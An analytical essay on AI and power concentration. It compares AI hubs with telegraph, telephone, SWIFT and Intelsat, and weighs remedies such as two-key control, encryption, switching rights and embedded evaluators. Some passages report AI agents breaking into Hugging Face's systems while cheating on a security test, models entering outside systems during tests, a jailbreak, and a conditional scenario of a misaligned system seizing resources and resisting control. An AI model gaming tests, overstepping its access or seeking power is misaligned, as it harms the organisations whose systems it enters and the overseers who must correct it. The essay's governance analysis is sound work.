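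Legal rights can protect people whose labour nobody needs. Pensioners don't work, yet governments are often afraid to cut their pensions because pensioners vote. But pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and officials and soldiers who depend on public support help to enforce election results. We therefore can't conclude from the case of pensioners that voting would still protect people if hardly anyone's work mattered.

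Sienicki and Sienicki add that handing decisions over to AI doesn't by itself make people permanently powerless. People may still be able to overrule the AI, replace it or change the institution that uses it. Their loss of influence becomes permanent only if they have no realistic way to regain it, and this step has the least evidence.

This argument doesn't depend on concentration, because a million small companies could each replace their staff with AI run on their own computers. The argument would therefore still apply if Google were broken up, although the change would probably be harder to reverse if most of the profits went to a few owners.

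### A misaligned system runs the infrastructure

Suppose that an AI system has goals its developers didn't intend, and that people give it wide permissions over networks, computing or payments. The system might use those permissions to gain resources and reduce interference, because both are useful for many different goals. The result could be a catastrophe if people noticed too late or couldn't take control back. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that this reasoning is conditional. It doesn't follow that every capable AI will seek power or resist being switched off.

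An AI system that ran a large cloud company's operations would have the access of an insider at a hub, like the Punjab National Bank staff who could send genuine messages over SWIFT. It could affect thousands of customers who had never chosen to trust it.

A company that runs every copy of a model can stop them all from one place. But if services such as hospitals and banks couldn't function without the model, the company might hesitate to switch it off over a suspicion that something was wrong. A faulty model could then keep running even though the company was able to stop it.

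AI's capabilities may grow faster than people's means of controlling them. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that this doesn't by itself prove that control is inadequate, since the safeguards may have started with a wide margin. A system may also be unsafe already, even if its capabilities aren't growing faster than the means of controlling it. To judge a particular system, people need to know what it is allowed to do and how quickly someone could stop it.

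### What 272 experts thought

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2025 survey of 272 experts on 24 risks, including power centralisation. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings over several rounds and can revise them after reading one another's reasons.

Assuming governments and companies take no new precautions, the experts on average expected power centralisation to have a severity of 3.47 out of 5, just behind three risks tied at 3.49. They gave it an average 18.0% chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030 (95% confidence interval 12.1% to 24.8%). With pragmatic precautions, their estimate fell to 11%. When all the experts chose their top three concerns, 23.5% included power centralisation, second to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

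The 18% covers more than the chance that someone uses AI to take over a country. The experts rated "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits" as one risk, so an expert mainly worried about inequality could also have given it a high score. Harm counted as catastrophic if it involved over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or damage such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. The financial threshold is only about ten times the highest estimate of losses from CrowdStrike's faulty update.

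The experts also gave these ratings only for risks in their own field, and people who study a danger may be unusually worried about it. Saeri and colleagues describe the results as beliefs rather than calibrated frequencies. They compare them with forecasting tournaments in which estimates of AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, but the tournaments defined catastrophe more strictly, for example as 800 million deaths.

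The experts agreed that AI users are extremely vulnerable to power centralisation. They considered the companies that supply computing and data only minimally vulnerable to most of the 24 risks, and gave those companies comparatively little responsibility for preventing the risks. If they are right, the owners of data centres have less reason than their customers to worry about these risks.

### Where the comparison with cables and banks holds

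An essay by the blogger aashishreddy compares AI with Britain's telegraph cables. Both need huge investments before they earn anything, and both depend on scarce inputs, such as landing rights and repair ships for the cables and advanced chips for AI. Whoever controls them can impose rules without a treaty, through everyday decisions about prices and access. Countries without their own AI industry might become "model-takers", much as other countries relied on British cables until wireless and rival cables gave them alternatives.

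The comparison with banking and communications networks is good for the power to deny access but weaker for network effects, because someone who asks an AI model for help with a contract gains little from the model's other users. High fixed costs explain more of the concentration in AI than network effects do.

The companies also do business with one another. Google competes with Anthropic but also rents computing to it, and SpaceX rents capacity to both. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are available through their cloud partners' services. These deals give rivals some reason to keep one another in business, but a supplier could also use them to put pressure on a competitor.

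### Where AI is different

Telegraph companies and banks carried out other people's decisions. A telegraph company could delay a general's order, but it couldn't plan his campaign. AI can do some of the work itself, so someone who controls it may need far fewer people to help.

If NSA analysts spent two minutes on each of the 150,000 SHAMROCK telegrams they reviewed in a month, the work would have taken 5,000 hours, or about 31 people working full time. If each telegram and the instructions for judging it came to 200 tokens, an AI model would have to read 30 million tokens, which would cost $30 a month at $1 per million tokens. An agency could then afford to examine everything it collected, without relying on analysts who might object.

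People's willingness to object also seems a weak safeguard, since the companies' staff cooperated with SHAMROCK for three decades. Using AI to replace people who would have obeyed anyway changes the resources an abuse requires, but not the chance that someone refuses to take part. Replacing people with AI matters most for acts so extreme that many would refuse, such as firing on a crowd.

Models are also easier to copy than cables, because people can steal a model's parameters or download an open-weight model. But a copy's usefulness depends on how many chips are available to run it. A company with a hundred times as many chips as its rival can run a hundred times as many copies of the same model, so it can get far more work done.

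Chips lose their importance quickly. Total computing power from Nvidia's chips has grown by about 2.3 times a year since 2019, according to Epoch AI. If someone captured 25% of the world's AI chips and could get no new ones while the total kept growing at that rate, their share after $t$ years would be

$$\frac{25\%}{2.3^t}$$

This is about 11% after one year and 5% after two, whereas a captured telegraph cable could stay useful for decades. But fast growth gives more power to whoever supplies new chips. The last two years of shipments make up a large majority of all AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, so a country that loses access to new chips soon falls far behind.

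The five leading AI developers have close rivals. By Epoch AI's median estimates, OpenAI had less than three times as much computing power as SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five, and its estimated range overlapped with Google DeepMind's. Users of one model can therefore usually find another that is nearly as good. However, all five developers are American, so a dispute with Washington could affect them all at once. Chinese developers publish capable open-weight models, but China is much further behind in chips than in models. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory (a key chip component) as China could supply in 2028, its chip output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

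AI could also make a short lead more valuable. If it made research ten times as fast, a developer six months ahead of its rivals would have a lead equal to five years of research at today's pace. People disagree about whether this could happen, which is one of the main reasons they disagree about a sudden takeover.

### The case for keeping computing concentrated

Concentration can make AI safer. Inspectors can check a few dozen large sites more thoroughly than thousands of small ones, and large sites are hard to hide. The 99 data centres that Epoch AI tracks have a combined capacity of 20.4 gigawatts, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. Cruzes explains that large training runs are also hard to move, because thousands of chips must work closely together at a site with enough power and cooling. If a regulator stopped a dangerous run at one site, the developer couldn't easily continue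 it elsewhere.

A central provider can also withdraw or repair a faulty model for everyone. Many experts in Saeri and colleagues' survey wanted precautions to start with the developers of general-purpose models, because one change there can reduce several risks. By the time a hospital or school notices a problem, it may be too late to prevent the worst harm.

These advantages depend on who does the inspecting. A government that wants to use AI against its opponents is unlikely to stop itself, and a company without rivals has fewer people looking for its mistakes. Amazon's researchers, for example, reported the jailbreak of Fable 5. A government can also order a pause for other reasons, such as to punish a company that criticises it.

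Having fewer developers might reduce the competitive pressure to release models before they are safe. The surveyed experts gave this competition a severity of 3.49 and a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe, almost the same as for power centralisation. Merging the leading developers could reduce the danger from competition but increase the danger from centralisation. It might not even reduce competition, since two companies, or two countries, can compete as intensely as ten.

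## Rules and designs that limit what a hub's controller can do

Merging AI developers would be less dangerous if something reliably limited what the merged company, and the government with power over it, could do. Laws, voting rules and technical designs already limit what the controllers of older hubs can do. Each works better against some of the five mechanisms than against others, as this table of rough judgements shows.

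| Remedy | Reading traffic | Denying access | Setting terms | Common failure | Capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to serve everyone | No effect | Limits owners, not states | Limits it | No effect | No effect |
| Ownership by users | Little effect | Limits managers, not states | Limits it | Little effect | Little effect |
| Two independent keyholders | Limits it | Limits misuse, but either can block | Little effect | Can worsen it | Limits it |
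| Encryption and keeping less data | Limits it strongly | Little effect | Little effect | Can worsen it if keys are lost | Limits what an intruder gets |
| Easy switching | Little effect | Reduces the harm | Limits it | Reduces the harm | Reduces the harm if users notice |
| Outside evaluators | Can worsen it | No effect | Can expose abuse | Can find faults early | Can expose it, but adds insiders |
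| Public computing | Shifts it to the state | Offers a substitute | Offers a substitute | Reduces it | Adds a target for later governments |

### Duties to serve everyone

Under common-carrier law, a telephone company can't turn paying customers away. In the United States, it was harder to decide whether AT&T also had to carry calls for its competitors.

Alexander Graham Bell's main patents expired in 1893 and 1894, and thousands of independent telephone companies entered the market. AT&T's market share fell from 95% in 1894 to 49% in 1907, according to *Remarks of FCC Commissioner Ajit Pai* (2013). Hundreds of towns had two telephone systems whose customers couldn't call each other, according to Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance*. AT&T bought many of its rivals and refused to connect the others to its long-distance lines.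 Congress made interstate telephone companies common carriers in 1910, but AT&T still refused to connect those rivals.

Under pressure from an antitrust suit, AT&T made three promises in a December 1913 letter known as the Kingsbury Commitment. It would sell its stake in Western Union, stop buying competing telephone companies if the federal regulator objected, and connect independent companies to its long-distance lines.

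The connection was poor. It covered only exchanges more than fifty miles apart, cost ten cents extra per call and required the whole call to travel over Bell wires. An independent company's customer could call a Bell customer, but not the other way round. Pai argues that the promise helped AT&T, because an independent company that could use Bell's long-distance lines had less reason to help build a rival network. Pai, himself a regulator, distrusted regulation, and Janson and Yoo take a more favourable view of the commitment. But although the connection let callers reach more people, his argument that it also made AT&T harder to replace is persuasive.

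In 1921 Congress let telephone companies merge with the regulator's approval, and by 1934 the regulator had approved 271 of 274 requests. By 1939 Bell had 83% of American telephones and 98% of the long-distance wire.

The government sued again in 1949, this time to separate AT&T from Western Electric, which made its equipment (History of Computer Communications). AT&T kept Western Electric in the 1956 settlement, but had to license its patents and stay out of most other businesses. In 1968 the Federal Communications Commission let customers attach other companies' equipment to AT&T's network. New long-distance companies such as MCI then began to compete with AT&T, but they needed its local exchanges to reach most customers and complained that it obstructed them.

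A third suit, filed in 1974, led to a settlement in 1982. AT&T gave up its local telephone companies, which became seven independent regional companies at the start of 1984 and had to give every long-distance company an equally good connection. Under the Kingsbury Commitment, AT&T had been required to help its competitors but still had a strong incentive to serve them poorly. The new regional companies had no long-distance business of their own to favour, so they had little to gain by giving MCI a worse line.

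The settlement left the local monopolies in place, and several of the regional companies later merged. One of them bought AT&T in 2005 and took its name.

Common carriage also doesn't protect customers from surveillance or from the state. The telegraph companies that gave the Army copies of their customers' telegrams were common carriers. A strict duty to serve everyone would stop AI providers from refusing customers whose politics they dislike, but it could also stop them from refusing someone who wants help with a weapon. A workable rule would have to say which refusals are legitimate, and whoever wrote the rule would gain some of the power that the providers lost.

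### Who owns the hub, and who votes

The banks that own SWIFT hold shares roughly in proportion to how much they use it. The central banks of the Group of Ten, a set of rich countries, oversee it, led by the National Bank of Belgium. They can't fine SWIFT and rely mostly on persuasion. They mainly want the network to stay secure and keep working.

These arrangements make it hard for SWIFT's managers to overcharge members or neglect the equipment. They give much less protection against governments. SWIFT told the overseeing central banks about the US Treasury's subpoenas in 2002, and the central banks decided that the matter was outside their role. The member banks couldn't have voted down the subpoenas, or the EU's 2012 order to disconnect Iranian banks, because any new directors they chose would have had to obey the same laws.

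Intelsat was an attempt to share control among governments. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries founded it in 1964 to own a worldwide system of communications satellites. Members had votes in proportion to their expected use, which gave the United States 60.1%. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes the rules that still gave US allies some influence.

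Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5% of the vote. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so the United States also needed some European votes. If the members couldn't agree within 60 days on certain matters, such as budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5%, and the United States could go ahead with those three allies. European members could therefore delay these decisions but not block them. Nobody could outvote the United States, because its share could never fall below 50.5%.

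Intelsat's satellites covered every inhabited continent by 1969. The Americans had accepted that the members would renegotiate the rules later. The new agreement of 1973 capped the American vote at 40% and took the system's management away from COMSAT, an American company. Regional satellites and then fibre-optic cables competed with Intelsat, and its members privatised it in 2001.

A 2025 report by Forethought, a research organisation, suggests Intelsat as a model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant mental work. The report doesn't claim that such a project is desirable, but a more detailed version, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), tentatively favours one. The project would have nine founding countries, including the United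 States, Britain, Japan and the Netherlands. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as whether to release a model, would need a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

The members would also agree not to train the most advanced models outside the project. This is meant to reduce racing, but the treaty would create a hub larger than any that exists now, and the proposal lists the concentration and abuse of power among its risks. AGI would also matter more to armies than Intelsat's satellites did, because a single AGI system might be able to do both civilian and military work, whereas armed forces built their own separate satellite systems. The United States gave up influence over Intelsat partly because everyone expected its technological lead to shrink. If it expected its lead in AI to grow,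 it would have less reason to accept a similar bargain.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom prefers a model closer to the present one. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that companies build AGI and that people and governments worldwide buy their shares. He argues that property rights are well established, whereas international bodies are often slow and none runs a leading AI project. Foreign investors would also have a reason to support the companies rather than race against them.

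Wide shareholding would spread a company's profits and some of the influence over it, but it wouldn't do much about orders from the host government. SWIFT has had owners in many countries and was still subject to government orders. Bostrom would have the host government promise not to nationalise the company, but leave it free to block products it considers unsafe. The US government didn't need to own any of Anthropic to take Fable 5 away from its users.

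### Two keys instead of one

A single controller with a 2% yearly chance of abusing a hub has about a 45% chance of doing so within 30 years. Suppose that using the hub's most dangerous powers requires two keyholders, each with an independent 2% chance of being willing to abuse them in a given year. The chance that both are willing in the same year is

$$0.02 \times 0.02 = 0.0004$$

or 0.04%. Over 30 years it comes to

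$$1 - (1 - 0.0004)^{30} \approx 1.2\%$$

Almost all of this improvement depends on the two people being independent. If one keyholder can persuade, bribe or frighten the other into helping half the time, the yearly chance of abuse is 0.02 × 0.5, or 1%, and the chance over 30 years is about 26%. If both report to the same minister, who can order them to turn their keys and has a 2% chance of abusing that power, the yearly chance is back above 2%, and the second keyholder adds hardly any safety.

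Keyholders may also share an interest even if no one gives them orders. Europol, for example, is a second keyholder in another jurisdiction and can block the US Treasury's requests for SWIFT messages, but it has a reason to approve them because European police forces benefit from the programme.

Requiring two keys makes it easier to stop legitimate work. If each keyholder is unreachable 1% of the time, the system is unusable about 2% of the time. Giving keys to three people and requiring any two reduces this to about 0.03%. But the yearly chance of abuse rises to about 0.12%, or 3.5% over 30 years, because any of three pairs could now misuse the system together.

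Forethought's 2026 proposal would encrypt an AI model's parameters and divide them among the project's nine founding countries, so that six of them would have to agree before anyone could use the model. The American government couldn't seize the data centres and run the model alone. The leaders of every founding country would also have access to switches that could shut the data centres down, which would make it more likely that somebody cuts off all the users. If any one leader could do this alone, and each had a 2% yearly chance of misusing the switch, the chance that at least one would misuse it in a given year would be 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17%.

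### Not holding the power at all

In end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices can read a message. In a simple version, each device creates a pair of related keys and publishes one of them. Anyone can use the published key to encrypt a message, but only the other key, which never leaves the device, can decrypt it. The hub that carries the message has no key to decrypt it, so neither the hub's staff nor a government with a warrant can read it there.

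The hub may still be able to read encrypted messages if it also hands out the published keys. It could give the sender its own key in place of the recipient's, read the message, and encrypt it again with the recipient's real key. Users can detect this by comparing their keys in person or through another channel, but few do.

Data minimisation means collecting and keeping only what a service needs. In 2016 an American grand jury demanded records about two telephone numbers from the company behind Signal, an encrypted messaging app. One number had no account, and for the other the company could supply only the dates the account was opened and last connected. It held no other data to hand over, so protecting the user didn't depend on the company resisting the order or on its employees being trustworthy.

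These designs don't stop a hub from disconnecting someone, and end-to-end encryption can't hide a prompt from an ordinary AI service, which has to read it. The designs also mean that a user who loses the only key loses the data, and that the hub can't easily detect fraud or other misuse.

### The right to leave

The EU Data Act's switching rules, which have applied since 12 September 2025, are meant to make it easier to change cloud providers. A provider can require at most two months' notice from a customer, and then normally has up to 30 days to help move the data (Mondaq, *The EU Data Act's Switching Framework*). The customer can retrieve data for at least another 30 days, after which the provider must erase it.

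From 12 January 2027, the EU's Data Act bars cloud providers from charging customers for switching to another provider. Until then, they may charge no more than the switch costs them, according to BEREC (2026), a body of European telecommunications regulators. The rules apply to foreign companies with customers in the EU. They will often cover AI delivered as a cloud service, although, according to NORDIA Law's *What Does Cloud Switching Under The Data Act Require Of Providers* (2026), the boundary isn't settled.

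The ban covers only part of the cost of leaving. Market Business News' *EU cloud switching fees end in January* points out that customers may still have to pay engineers to reconnect their applications, pay two providers during the move, and pay a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early. Providers can also still charge customers who permanently use two clouds the actual cost of moving data out, which makes it more expensive to keep a working backup. If a move cost a company €500,000, of which €20,000 was the old provider's fee for transferring the data, abolishing that fee would save 4%.

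OVHcloud, which wants to win customers from the American cloud providers, told customers that the greater obstacles to switching are technical, such as data in proprietary formats and staff trained on one provider's tools (TechRadar's *The EU is banning cloud switching fees*). The Data Act requires providers of many services to export data in a commonly used format if no standard exists, but exported data alone doesn't give a customer a working application on the new provider's systems.

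By late 2026 the law had given customers clearer contractual rights and a date for the end of fees. AWS and Google already offered some free transfers, though customers had to apply for them (TechRound). Public buyers in the Nordic countries increasingly asked suppliers for a credible exit plan, even in Norway, where the law didn't yet apply. Enforcement was uneven. In February 2026 Denmark had a national law to enforce the rules, Germany had a draft and Latvia had neither, according to *Data Act across the EU* (2026). BEREC complained that no European body coordinated the national authorities. It was too early to measure whether more customers were switching. According to Tyagi's *Can Europe's Digital Markets Act and Data Act Rein in Cloud Hyperscalers?* (2026), three American companies still had over three-quarters of the world's public cloud market at the start of 2026.

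The law best suits a customer who dislikes a price rise and has months to plan a move. It would have been little help to someone who lost Fable 5 within hours.

### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

Most of the new checks on AI providers in 2026 were voluntary. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a security test. Anthropic also disclosed that its models had got into outside organisations' systems during tests. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside them with roughly the access of an employee. Later that month, they signed a White House accord along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI. The signatories promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), but the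 accord imposed no regulation.

Anthropic chose Faculty, which is owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays for the work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators had argued against this kind of commercial tie in an open letter. Anthropic later said it was giving similar access to METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI (Anthropic).

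On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's team of six is to spend four months checking whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi approves of all four choices but says the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

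The companies also have some control over what the evaluators publish. Citing unnamed sources, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that both companies were seeking strict editorial control in early October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it only removes confidential information. Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI may not remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how any deletions affect its conclusions, which is useful because readers will at least know that something is missing.

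Even a fully independent evaluator may not find the answer. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that test results are informative about other settings. Evaluators with inside access could also leak secrets, and Reuters reports that the companies discussed having staff watch them work. Encrypting the test is a partial solution. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes Google DeepMind researchers as saying that in their setup "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

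Apollo's questions are about whether a model might disobey its developers, so a model that helped its developers spy on customers could pass. To detect such spying, auditors would also have to examine who gives the model instructions, who can read customers' data and what governments have asked for. In January 2026, AVERI, an organisation that promotes independent auditing, proposed a framework with four levels of assurance, but companies don't have to reach any of them.

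Some of OpenAI's obligations are firmer. When it restructured in 2025, state attorneys general obtained commitments that leave its nonprofit in control of safety and security decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the restructuring, argues that the nonprofit is therefore accountable for how OpenAI handled the July incident.

### State orders and public computing

The Data Act requires cloud providers to take measures, such as encryption and audits, against unlawful access by foreign governments to non-personal data held in Europe (Hogan Lovells Cadwalader (2026)). Providers must also publish these measures (Levitina (2026), in *Managing SaaS Contracts Under The EU Data Act*). These duties are in force, but they don't override the US Cloud Act, so an American provider that can decrypt its customers' data might have to break one of the two laws. Encryption protects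 the data much better if only the customer has the key.

In the United States, companies and their customers can challenge orders in court, as Anthropic did against the Defense Department. But access to Fable 5 returned before any court had ruled on whether the order to cut it off was lawful. Anthropic has suggested that Congress set out a transparent process for blocking unsafe models. Such a process would help only if it worked quickly, or if the government had to go through it before cutting users off.

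Public computing can give some users an alternative to private providers. The American NAIRR programme and Europe's EuroHPC already give researchers access to publicly funded machines, and Marciniak wants universities to have more of this capacity. Public capacity is still small by commercial standards. JUPITER, the largest EuroHPC machine, has about 24,000 advanced Nvidia chips, which provide roughly 1.4% of the computing power that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

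A government that runs the computers can read what people do on them, favour some users and cut off others. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, looks for ways to limit this power in the work of Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. In the systems that lasted, users generally helped make the rules, monitored one another and punished violations proportionately. Universities could share a supercomputer in a similar way, with an elected committee to divide up the time and published records of who used it. But unlike farmers, who can dig an irrigation channel themselves, the universities would need a government to pay for the machine, and that government could still stop paying.
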